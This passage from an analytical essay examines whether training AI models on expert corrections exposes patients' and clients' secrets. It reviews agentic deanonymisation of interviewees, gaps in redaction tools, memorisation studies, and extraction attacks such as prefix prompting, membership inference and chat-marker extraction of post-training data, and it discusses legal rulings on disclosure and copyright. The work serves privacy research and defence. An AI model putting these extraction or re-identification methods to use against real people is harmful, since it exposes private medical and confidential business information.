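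The first attack on the anonymity of Anthropic's interviews came within a day of their release. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who mentioned published work and traced six of them to specific publications, for less than 50 cents and in about four minutes each. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, which a hospital could not say of Ms R, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

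Lermen and colleagues report that earlier language models tested by Nyffenegger and colleagues named many people from Wikipedia text but struggled to do so from anonymised judgments. This suggests that anonymising judgments gave some protection against those models, but it is weak evidence about agents that can look up a case in the news.

In the experiments on interviews and online accounts, the person identified was the one speaking or writing. The writer of a correction is the lawyer or doctor, not the client or patient. But identifying a doctor may be enough to identify a patient when the doctor is a specialist who treats only a few people with porphyria.

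### Scrubbed hospital notes

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Philter, a common de-identification tool, to remove identifiers from 222,949 medical notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to guess six facts from the scrubbed text: sex, borough, local income, type of insurance, and the month and year of the note. They looked up which patients matched the guesses and picked one of them at random.

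The best version of this attack found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common answers (0.0091%). The attack relied on the hospital's complete list of patients, which few outsiders would have. But the model was tiny by current standards and could not search the web or use other information about the patient.

A rate of one in 300 is low, but it is an average over all the patients, so we can infer little from it about Ms R., whose diagnosis is far rarer than most. Jiang and colleagues also measured how well a model could identify a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the scrubbed note and 82.8 from the original. Scrubbing therefore removed only a small part of the note's information about where a patient lived.

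### What redaction tools miss

Those experiments assume that the tools find the listed identifiers, which they do not always do. The best recent figures come from a test that Maier ran with colleagues and describes in *The Text Beside the Image* (2026). They combined 13 detectors and removed anything that at least one flagged. The combination caught 99.98% of references to people in 400 German discharge letters, 99.58% in English court judgments and 99.06% in a large set of company emails, but it also removed a lot of harmless text, particularly from the emails. When Maier required two detectors to agree, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816.

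Single tools do worse, especially on unfamiliar text. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that one model found only 39% of the names in nursing notes unlike those it had trained on, while simple dictionary tools found 97%. The tool that Garcia-Isern, Arcas and colleagues built for Spanish and Catalan notes missed about one identifier in eight (*Bilingual Clinical De-Identification in Free-Text Annotations*). Organisations can be harder to find than people, which matters for anonymising contracts. In Arabic text, Maier's combination of tools caught 88% of references to people but only 61% of all identifiers, including organisations and places.

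Even a tool that rarely misses an identifier may miss one in a long document. If it finds 99% of identifiers and a note contains ten, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, assuming that the misses are independent. Most missed identifiers would be harmless, since a stray "James" identifies nobody. The vendor can also replace the identifiers it finds with realistic false ones, so that a reader cannot tell which names are real. But even finding every identifier would not make Ms R. anonymous, because these tools are not meant to remove mentions of porphyria.

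### Keeping the lesson

Rewriting a text can protect people better than masking names. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested a rewriting system on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already traced to their speakers. The system first searches the web to learn which details give the speaker away, then rewrites only those passages. It produces several versions and keeps the one from which another model can infer least, choosing the more useful version if there is a tie. Depending on the attacking model, agents could still identify 26 to 40 of the speakers after Presidio had masked the text, but only 0 to 7 after the best versions of this rewriting.

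The rewritten interviews kept 72–76% of the information that the researchers had defined as useful. That may be enough for someone studying how scientists use AI, who can do without any one detail. A correction can lose less, because it is useless if the missing quarter includes the diagnosis.

A vendor can safely change some details of Ms R.'s note instead of deleting them. For example, it could replace the bride's diet with a religious fast and keep the same lesson. It can also change dates easily. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the length of a treatment. But swapping the disease for a more common one would usually make the doctor's advice wrong, so a doctor should check any automatic rewrite.

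### Whether laboratory attacks exaggerate the risk

Ford and colleagues think the danger to patients is very low in practice. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none on clinical text. Only one involved data that met a recognised standard, and that attack identified 13 people in every 100,000. They also cite a study of American breaches between 2019 and 2021, which exposed more than 90 million health records without any known case of a patient being re-identified or harmed.

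The evidence from breaches is weak. Most of those records came from hospitals' internal servers or emails, so many presumably already had names on them and nobody needed to re-identify anyone. A neighbour who recognises Ms R. is unlikely to report it. The review is more relevant, but the attacks it covers did not use language models on free text, as attackers now can.

They estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker can get at the text. Their main argument is that the third is close to zero in Britain's secure research environments, because approved researchers work inside a controlled system and cannot bring in other data. This is a good argument when a hospital trains its own model in such an environment, but it doesn't apply when a vendor copies corrections to its own servers,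 where staff may have web access and the original recordings. The calculation also leaves out identifying facts that the software is designed to keep.

The laboratory results overstate the risk to a typical person. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. Similarly, Wen and Li's agents named about 47% of people chosen for their public profiles but only 3.4% of Anthropic's real interviewees. Most patients also leave far less online about their illnesses than scientists do about their research. But an acquaintance of Ms R. doesn't need the web to identify her, and a competitor of Tarnbrook's has a better reason to look than any researcher.

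Companies can also be fined for a mistake about anonymity before anyone proves harm. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over patient data that was supposed to be anonymous but was not.

A vendor that combines several detectors and removes incidental details from routine edits can reasonably treat the result as anonymous. It should not treat Ms R.'s note as anonymous while the note still mentions porphyria, unless an expert has considered who will receive it and what else they know. If the vendor trains on the note anyway and deletes it afterwards, her privacy depends on whether the model can repeat it.

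## How much models memorise of the data used in post-training

Deleting Ms R.'s note after training protects her only if the model has not also retained it. Training adjusts a language model's weights to make text like the training documents more probable, rather than storing the documents themselves. Any one record usually causes only a slight change in the model's general behaviour. But sometimes the weights retain enough of a record for the model to reproduce it, or to reveal that it was in the training data. Researchers call this *memorisation*, and their estimates of how common it is depend a good deal on how they measure it.

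### What counts as memorising

Memorisation is *verbatim* if the model repeats a passage word for word. Researchers usually require a long match, such as 30 or 50 tokens, because short matches can occur by chance. *Near-verbatim* memorisation allows small changes, and *semantic* memorisation keeps the content but not the wording.

| Kind of memorisation | What a model trained on the lawyer's comment might write |
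|---|---|
| Verbatim | Tarnbrook's insurer cut its cover to £2 million after the seal failures in Rotterdam. |
| Near-verbatim | Tarnbrook's insurers cut cover to £2m after seal failures in Rotterdam. |
| Semantic | A pump maker lost much of its liability insurance when its seals leaked at a Dutch port. |

All three would harm Tarnbrook. A filter that blocks copied text would probably miss the paraphrase. A test for 30-token runs would also miss "£2 million", which is only a few tokens long and may be the whole secret.

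*Extraction* means getting a model to output training data that it has memorised. The usual laboratory method is a prefix attack, in which the researcher gives the model the beginning of a training record and checks whether it produces the rest. The attacker therefore needs part of the record, but may already have it. Corvane, for example, has a signed copy of the indemnity, so it already holds the right beginning if the training record put the lawyer's comment straight after the clause.

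In *membership inference*, an attacker measures the probability a model assigns to a text. An unusually high probability suggests that the text was in the training set. The attacker must already have the text, so the method would reveal little about most contracts. It matters more when being in the training set is itself a secret. If a model were trained only on an addiction clinic's notes, showing that a particular note was in the training set would show that the note's subject was a patient there.

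### Repetition, size and share

The best controlled evidence on what raises memorisation comes from *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). To study memorisation, Wei and colleagues trained the open Hubble models from scratch in pairs. One model in each pair learned from ordinary web text, and the other from the same text with planted passages, including book extracts, biographies, chat logs and test questions. Wei and colleagues randomly chose whether each passage would appear never, once, or 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They can therefore separate memorisation from good guessing, because the passages that never appeared are otherwise just like the rest.

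The eight main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Repetition had a large effect. The table shows how well the best of four membership tests worked on biographies in the largest model. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Times the biography appeared | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.686 |
| 16 | 0.897 |
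| 64 | 1.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter models memorised passages after fewer repetitions than the smaller models did. With the same number of repetitions, models memorised less from the 500-billion-token corpus than from the 100-billion-token one, because each passage made up a smaller share of the training set.

Rewording a record does not prevent memorisation. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrased biographies and could still recover personal details. When there were many paraphrases, an attacker who knew only the person's name did better against the larger of these models than against one trained on exact copies. This is a problem for corrections because a developer may turn one edit into an example to imitate, several preference pairs and a rubric, all containing the same secret.

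Post-training differs most from pre-training in how large a share of the training set each record makes up. A 1,000-token correction would make up about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the size of the one used to pre-train Meta's Llama 3. Post-training sets are far smaller, so the same correction would make up a far larger share.

| Training set | Tokens | Share taken up by the correction |
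|---|---|---|
| Pre-training corpus like Llama 3's | 15 trillion | About 7 parts in 100 billion |
| OLMo 2's examples to imitate | 1.3 billion | About 8 parts in 10 million |
| Small specialist post-training set | 10 million | 1 part in 10,000 |

The correction's share of the specialist set is 1.5 million times its share of the pre-training corpus. Developers also often train on a post-training set several times, so the model is trained repeatedly even on a record that appears only once in the set. Post-training also comes last, and the Hubble models forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of their training but retained more than usual from passages that appeared only in the last quarter.

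This does not mean the correction is 1.5 million times as likely to leak, because Wei and colleagues studied only pre-training and varied the corpus size only fivefold. In post-training, developers often adjust a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they usually train the model to predict the answers but not the prompts. The arithmetic is a good reason not to rely on reassuring results from pre-training, but only experiments on post-training can show how much models memorise during it.

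### Recovering a post-training set from an open model

Barbero and colleagues tried to extract OLMo 2's published post-training data from the model. A chat model receives each conversation with special markers that show whose turn it is, and developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training. A model given only the opening marker therefore tends to write the kind of text that followed it in post-training, beginning with a user's question.

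They generated a million such outputs from the 13-billion-parameter version. To find matches, they compared each output with all the examples that OLMo 2 had learned to imitate, using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as memorisation, a threshold they chose by reading examples. Comparing the strings of characters had found almost nothing and, by a conservative estimate, would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they could extract.

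They then post-trained the base version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 of the extracted examples. On most benchmarks, the resulting model came close to one trained on the original examples, but it did worse on a test of following instructions (50% against 66%) and on one of the maths tests (17% against 21%).

This is strong evidence that a competitor could recover much of what makes a set of corrections valuable, but weaker evidence that it could recover secrets. One of the reported matches was a multiple-choice maths question that the model reproduced with mostly different options. The match scored 0.986 on embedding similarity but only 0.699 on a comparison of the characters. An indemnity with a £3 million cap would probably match Tarnbrook's on embedding similarity too, but it would reveal nothing about Tarnbrook's insurance.

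The examples that OLMo 2 memorised best also tended to have similar examples elsewhere in its training data, such as many other versions of the same reasoning problem. A set of legal corrections would contain many examples similar to the lawyer's advice never to leave an indemnity uncapped, but might contain none similar to the seal failures in Rotterdam. So the expertise in a correction is probably easier to extract than the client's secret, which is good for Tarnbrook but bad for a law firm that hopes to keep its know-how to itself.

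### 10,000 patients at Yale

The most direct evidence about medical records comes from Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to help with diagnosis, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They left the identifiers in to see how much the models would retain. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's first diagnosis was correct in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6%.

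Researchers measured copying by giving a model the opening of a training record and looking for runs of 30 tokens that matched the original. The results for Llama 3 show why a comparison with the model before it was trained on those records is essential.

| Length of the opening | Responses with a copied run, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% |

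The model reproduced some long runs of text even before training, presumably because hospital notes contain many stock phrases. Training roughly quadrupled the rate of reproduction for long openings.

Li and colleagues then searched 10,000 of the trained model's responses for protected health information. An automatic tool flagged possible identifiers, and people checked each one against the patient's original notes. They confirmed 3,192 instances: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

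That number is alarming, but it does not mean the model exposed 3,192 patients, because one response can contain several identifiers. More than two-thirds of the instances are dates or ages, some of which a model could get right by luck. The researchers' example of a name is the signature of a doctor reporting a scan, so some of the 901 names probably belong to staff. They also started from real patients' notes, which a stranger would not have.

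De-identification would have removed most of these details, but not everything sensitive. In 200 responses that overlapped substantially with the originals, Li and colleagues found 98 sensitive details outside the standard definitions, such as histories of substance use, family relationships and unusual treatments. They also found 30 identifiers that the tool had missed, but 23 of these were patients' genders, which HIPAA's safe harbour list does not include. The 98 details are more worrying for Ms R., because no ordinary filter would remove her diagnosis.

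Stopping training early reduces copying only a little. In the other model, copying had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen and the copying rate had risen from 7.53% to 11.61%. A developer who stops at the most accurate point avoids only the last part of that increase.

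Memorisation also depends on how carefully a developer trains a model. A published medical model, PMC-LLaMA, copied 30-token sequences from its training questions in 18.2% of responses on one benchmark. When Li and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same questions, the rate was 3%. They suspect that the original developers trained PMC-LLaMA for too long.

### Names that appear only in the prompt

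The prompt in the correction of Ms R.'s discharge note contains her initial and town, but the doctor's edit does not. A model can therefore learn to produce the edit without ever producing either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models memorise such details anyway.

Researchers in Munich fine-tuned models on three sets of documents in which personal details appeared only in the input. One set contained 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, from which the model learned to write a follow-up plan. The others contained 2,553 pathology reports and about 30,000 synthetic financial documents. To attack a model, the researchers gave it the 50 tokens before a person's name and checked whether it supplied the name. In a stronger version of the attack, they also gave it the name's first letter.

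Without the first letter, the attack on the discharge summaries recovered almost nothing. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, produced one correct name both before and after training, and on the pathology reports it produced none either time. Rates were much higher on the synthetic documents, but the base model, which had never trained on them, already got 10.0% of the names right, and training raised that only to 11.3%.

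In the stronger attack on the discharge summaries, the base model completed 25 names correctly, and the trained model averaged 46 over five training runs. One run of 91 raised that average, and the other four produced between 29 and 36. The number of different names did not rise, with 15 before training and an average of 14 after it. In larger models, training sometimes reduced the number of correct names. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it fell from 83 to 48.

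Training did leave some trace in the small model, which became much more confident about the names in the summaries and more often guessed the name of someone else in the data. More elaborate prompts produced tens of thousands of names that matched someone in the summaries, but they produced about as many from the base model. German surnames are public knowledge, so many of these matches must have been coincidences.

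Repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the attack recovered a name. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

They also tried four remedies:

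- **Differential privacy** limits how much any one record can change the model during training.
- **Unlearning** trains the finished model to make chosen names less probable.
- **Regularisation** applies the same pressure during the original training.
- **Preference training** shows the model pairs of texts and rewards it for preferring the one with the names masked.

The table gives results for the small Llama model on the discharge summaries. The figures are averages over several training runs, except those for the base model and regularisation.

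| Model | Quality of follow-up plans (maximum 1) | Correct names, given the first letter | Names of anyone in the data, without the first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.523 | 25 | 1,940 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 46 | 1,562 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27 | 327 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29 | 1,631 |
| Regularisation | 0.677 | 6,841 | 5,388 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31 | 1,343 |

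Regularisation failed, leaving a model that kept repeating a small set of names. Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best remedies cut direct memorisation by only about 40%. That seems too pessimistic, because the base model scored 25 without training on any of the summaries. Differential privacy brought the trained model's score down to 27, removing nearly all of the increase from training. The best remedy also depended on the model's size. In the model with 8 billion parameters, preference training cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3, while with differential privacy it was 50.

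The study focuses on names and covers models of up to 12 billion parameters, trained by adjusting a small set of added weights. Within those limits, it suggests that identifiers in the prompt pose a modest risk if the model never has to write them.

### Facts that only the expert knew

The expert's edit is more dangerous. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested what happens when a model does have to write the secret. They trained models to turn a rough email into a polished one, which is close to what a correction teaches, and planted a four-digit code in some of the polished emails. In one version, the rough email also contained the code, and in another they blacked it out there.

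To detect even faint memories, they ranked all 10,000 possible codes by how probable the trained model found them when the code was hidden. They then calculated the true code's *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3, while a code in the middle of the list, where it would typically fall by chance, has an exposure of 1.

The researchers repeated both versions of the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the task of sorting bank customers' questions. The code's median exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances when the code was missing from the input, but stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when the code was included. The model trained with the code in its input had learned to copy it from there, and when the researchers substituted a different code, it copied that one every time.

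Many corrections resemble the version with the missing code, because experts often add facts the AI could not have known. The £2 million figure appears in neither the lawyer's prompt nor the AI's draft. The lawyer knew it from working for Tarnbrook, so a model trained on the edit can predict it only by associating it with Tarnbrook and Corvane. The diagnosis of porphyria is also missing from the doctor's prompt and the AI's draft.

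If the training record included Tarnbrook's insurance policy, the model could learn to read the limit from the policy instead of memorising it. Adding a confidential document might therefore make the finished model safer, although the provider would store more of Tarnbrook's secrets and expose them to its reviewers. Replacing the companies' names in the prompt seems a better way for developers to protect clients, because anything the model then memorised would be about an unnamed supplier.

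These tests used random codes, which differ from real confidential facts such as insurance limits, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from a single test of this kind. The other secrets in the training set made a large difference. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often. When a code appeared in training also mattered, though not always in the direction that Hubble suggests. GPT-OSS-20B memorised late codes best when training steps were of constant size, but worst when the steps shrank towards the end, as they do in many training runs. A provider that plants a few fake secrets and fails to recover them therefore has little evidence that its model is safe.

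### Imitation, preferences and reinforcement learning

The ways of training on a correction differ in how directly they push the model to write the expert's words.

| Method | How the doctor's edit affects the model |
|---|---|
| Imitation (supervised fine-tuning) | Training makes the edited note more probable, token by token. |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Training makes the edited note more probable relative to the AI's draft. |
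| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | The pair trains a separate reward model, whose scores then guide the main model. |
| Reinforcement learning with a rubric | The model writes its own drafts, and a grader scores them against criteria based on the edit. |

One would expect imitation to cause the most memorisation and reinforcement learning the least, and early evidence supported this. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a 2024 study of RLHF by Pappu and colleagues found that most of what a model had memorised during fine-tuning remained after RLHF, but there was little sign that it memorised the data used for the reward model or for reinforcement learning.

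Later work makes this less reassuring. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that membership inference can succeed against preference data, whether the developer used DPO or reinforcement learning. DPO also trains the final model directly on the expert's words, without a reward model in between, so a provider that uses it cannot rely on the RLHF results.

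Barbero and colleagues found that models can memorise reinforcement-learning data too. They generated 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model that learned to reason by practising on maths questions. Some outputs repeated a training question word for word, then worked through it and gave the correct answer. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's probability of generating some questions from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. This surprised the researchers because the training rewards good answers and does not require the model to write the questions. They could not explain the increase.

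In a legal practice environment, the partner's request and the client's file take the place of the maths question. A long file, especially one that resembles many others, would probably be much harder for a model to memorise than a short maths problem. But a provider should not assume that the file is safe just because the model only practised on it.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more likely to reveal data it memorised earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested models on 200 email addresses of employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails are public, excluding addresses that followed an obvious pattern. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on 1,052 factual questions unrelated to email. Afterwards, the share of addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 could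 produce rose from 15.5% to 37%, and the share for the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 0.5% to 5%. The models never produced any of the fictional addresses that the researchers used as a check.

The models' scores on a general knowledge test held up, and they refused requests for addresses about as often as before, so a developer who looked only at those measures would have noticed nothing. The addresses came from pre-training, where copies of the Enron emails may well have appeared many times, and the results might differ for a lawyer's comment that appears once. Even so, if a provider fine-tunes a model on corrections and then does any further training, a leak test run before the last stage is out of date.

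### Leaks in ordinary use

Most of these experiments measure what a determined attacker can extract, but most users make ordinary requests, such as asking for help drafting a contract. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared attacks with ordinary use for three open models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. They checked every output against the models' entire training data and counted the outputs that copied at least 50 consecutive tokens.

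| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied run |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The models rarely copied long passages of ordinary prose. The high copying rates without a prompt came mostly from licences, code and other stock text. Even the prefix attack produced the document's true continuation only 1.0–2.2% of the time, and its other matches came from elsewhere in the training data.

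These results temper the more alarming experiments, but Tarnbrook can take less comfort from them than most people can. A Corvane lawyer who asks the same drafting tool for an indemnity in a pump supply contract could type a request that closely resembles the one in the training record, and copying rose as prompts came closer to the training data. A count of 50-token runs would also miss a leaked figure or a paraphrase. According to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), Sander and colleagues found that the amount a model memorises verbatim does not necessarily predict what someone can learn by asking it plain questions.

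Barmina and colleagues tested only models that had not been through post-training, and they warn against applying the results to post-trained models. Post-training could make a model more or less likely to repeat its training data.

### Open and closed models

Whether an outsider can exploit memorisation depends partly on who holds the weights. The attack on OLMo 2 works because anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the markers around the conversation. The provider of a closed model adds those markers itself, so an attacker would have to imitate them in an ordinary message, which Barbero and colleagues consider harder but not necessarily impossible. Someone with the weights can also calculate the exact probabilities that membership inference relies on, make unlimited attempts, bypass any filter on the output and train the model further. The provider of a closed model can restrict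 all of this, and can withdraw the model if it leaks training data.

Keeping a model's weights private limits access to what the model has memorised, but does not reduce how much it has memorised. Barmina and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from commercial models, which shows that closed models can be made to repeat their training data. A popular book probably appears in the training data many times, so this does not show that the same method would recover a single correction.

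Closed models are also much harder for outsiders to check. The experiments on OLMo 2 were possible only because its developers had published the training data, and few commercial providers do that. A law firm has to rely on the provider's own tests. It should ask whether the tests included secrets that appeared only in the expert's edit, whether the provider compared the results with those from a model that had never seen the records, and whether it tested the final version of the model.

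Who can use the model matters even more to Tarnbrook. If only its own law firm can use it, Corvane cannot ask it about Rotterdam. If the provider trains its general product on the correction, Corvane's lawyers may be able to paste in the signed indemnity and see what the model writes next.

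## Whether training on a secret counts as disclosing it

If Corvane's lawyers got the Rotterdam story out of a model, somebody would clearly have disclosed it. But before anyone can know what users will extract, the law firm has to decide whether letting a provider train on the comment is itself a disclosure.

### The argument that it does

The argument has five premises:

1. The provider receives the comment, and the provider is an outsider.
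2. The provider's employees or contractors may read it.
3. Training leaves some of the comment in the model's weights.
4. People outside the law firm can query the model.
5. A lawyer who gives a client's information to outsiders, or puts it within their reach, discloses it.

If all five are true, the firm may have made two disclosures. It discloses the comment to the provider when the comment reaches the provider's servers, even if the model retains none of it. It discloses the comment to the model's users only if someone can extract the secret from the model.

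Receipt alone is a weak basis for calling something a disclosure. The New York City Bar Association notes that ethics authorities have long let lawyers who take reasonable precautions store client files with cloud companies, without treating this as disclosure to a third party. But its AI task force admits that the comparison may be of limited use, because an AI system is meant to work with the content of what users enter. A storage company has no reason to open the Tarnbrook file, whereas a provider building a post-training set chooses records for their content, and someone may well read the lawyer's edit to check that it is an improvement.

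### The argument that it does not

The task force's technical argument relies largely on a paper by Robert Mahari, a member of the group that wrote the report. Mahari argues that a model is about 1,000 times as likely to reproduce a passage that appears ten times in its training data as one that appears once. A single user's privileged input is unique, so it will almost certainly make only a tiny contribution to the general patterns the model learns. Even if a fragment survives, it carries no record of who typed it, when or why.

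Stout (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank. He argues that memorisation is rare and mostly affects repetitive or predictable text, so the people most exposed are those with a lot of information about them online. He cites a study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated more than 600,000 outputs from GPT-2, an early language model, and confirmed 604 memorised passages, a rate of about 0.1%.

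That rate is too low, because Carlini's team checked only 1,800 of the outputs, chosen as the likeliest to contain training text, and about a third of those did. Tarnbrook needs to know whether a model would complete this one comment for a reader who pastes in the signed indemnity, which a rate per output doesn't measure. A model that seldom repeats its training data may still do so.

The task force also argues that telling an outsider a secret normally waives privilege because the outsider might testify, volunteer the secret or have to produce it in court, and that a computation can do none of these. This is a good reason not to treat a model as a person. But a provider has staff who can testify and logs it can be ordered to produce, so the argument covers only the part of the process that no human sees and no log records.

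### When the training set is small

Mahari and Stout mostly have very large training sets in mind. The task force acknowledges in a footnote that fine-tuning can cause more memorisation than reinforcement learning does, and that a model may be trained on an example in a small curated set several times. It sets these points aside because it is concerned with consumers' inputs that no provider has selected for fine-tuning. Experts' corrections, however, are among the records a provider is most likely to select.

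Mahari's own figure is then a reason for concern. If a developer turned the lawyer's edit into five training examples and trained on them twice, the model would be exposed to the text ten times. If the ratio held in post-training, the text would be about 1,000 times as likely to reappear as after one exposure.

Stout's claim that unpredictable text rarely reappears also has an exception. Random codes are unpredictable, yet OpenAI's researchers found that a model memorised four-digit codes after 16 appearances when the codes were only in the answer. But Szep and colleagues recovered hardly any names that appeared only in prompts, and the Hubble models retained only a faint trace of a biography they had seen once. So the task force is probably right about a sentence that enters a huge training set once, but its reassurance doesn't extend to an expert's answer that a developer uses repeatedly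 in a small one.

Even if the weights don't record which account the comment came from, that is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the comment itself names Tarnbrook.

The task force concedes in another footnote that waiver typically depends on whether someone made a disclosure, not on whether the outsider can later remember it. A lawyer who tells a stranger on a train about Rotterdam has disclosed the secret even if the stranger soon forgets it. Evidence that models forget is therefore a good reply to the claim that training discloses the secret to every user, but it doesn't address the claim that the firm has disclosed it to the provider.

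Stout avoids this difficulty by setting aside whether the training itself is lawful. He argues that American privacy law mainly penalises disclosure and misuse, and that HIPAA does not cover a general developer outside health care. That is right about a company that collects text from the web, but a hospital's note-writing vendor is a business associate, and HIPAA restricts both how it may use Ms R.'s record and with whom it may share it.

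The better view is that a firm discloses the comment to the provider when it sends it for training, and needs authority to disclose it. Whether the firm also discloses the comment to the model's users depends on how likely they are to extract it from the model.

### Whether a model contains its training data

A German court has ruled on something close to the third premise in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in OpenAI's models. GEMA had obtained them without deceptive prompts, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), and the court found it unnecessary to decide how memorisation works in detail.

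In *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, Meese (2025) explains that the court found OpenAI reproduced the lyrics both by memorising them in the model and by showing them to users. Germany's exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to prepare the training material, but not the training itself. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court.

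The Munich Regional Court took the same view in July 2026, when it held the AI music company Suno liable to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds the picture or song.

The English High Court had reached the opposite result a week before the OpenAI ruling, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported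 or dealt with in the UK.

In *Getty v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that Stability AI's model was not an infringing copy, because its weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman (2025), *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). She later gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The appeal reached a hearing in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*), so her ruling may not be final.

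The English and German courts reached different answers partly because the claimants made different cases. GEMA could show a model reproducing particular lyrics. Getty mainly argued that Stability's model was an infringing copy as soon as it was made, because the training had involved copies. One can reject that argument and still accept that a model contains any text it will write out in full. Carlini explains why in *Privacy copyright and generative models*. When GPT-2 receives no meaningful input and writes a long passage from its training data, coincidence is so unlikely that the words must have come from the weights.

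German regulators and judges disagree with each other as well. The Hamburg data-protection authority's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argued that a language model stores no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and keeps mathematical relationships between them, and the authority did not think occasional leaks of training data showed otherwise. People could therefore exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. The authority also thought unlawful training would not make using the finished model unlawful, though the training still had to comply with the GDPR. Five months later, the EDPB decided that regulators must examine each model.

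California's legislature took a position closer to the Munich court's in 2024, when it amended the state's privacy statute to recognise that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. Stout reads the statute as covering weights only if someone can reasonably link them to a person or the model discloses the information. The amendment makes that reading hard to defend for a model that can produce Ms R.'s diagnosis.

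These answers need care when the subject is secrecy, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something, whereas confidentiality protects the facts. If a model writes that a pump maker lost much of its insurance after seals leaked at a Dutch port, it may reveal a secret without copying anyone's wording. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) criticises engineers and lawyers for conflating memorisation with copying. A court would make a similar mistake if it treated the absence of a copy as proof that a client's secret was safe. *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026) warns more generally that the boundary between privacy and copyright law is blurring and that companies exploit this.

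The Munich approach is still useful as evidence. If ordinary prompts reliably produce the Rotterdam story, we can conclude that the model holds it without a theory of neural networks. But a law firm that sent the story to a provider without permission cannot use *Getty* as an excuse, because the provider has a copy of the comment regardless of what the weights contain.

### Skill and secrets

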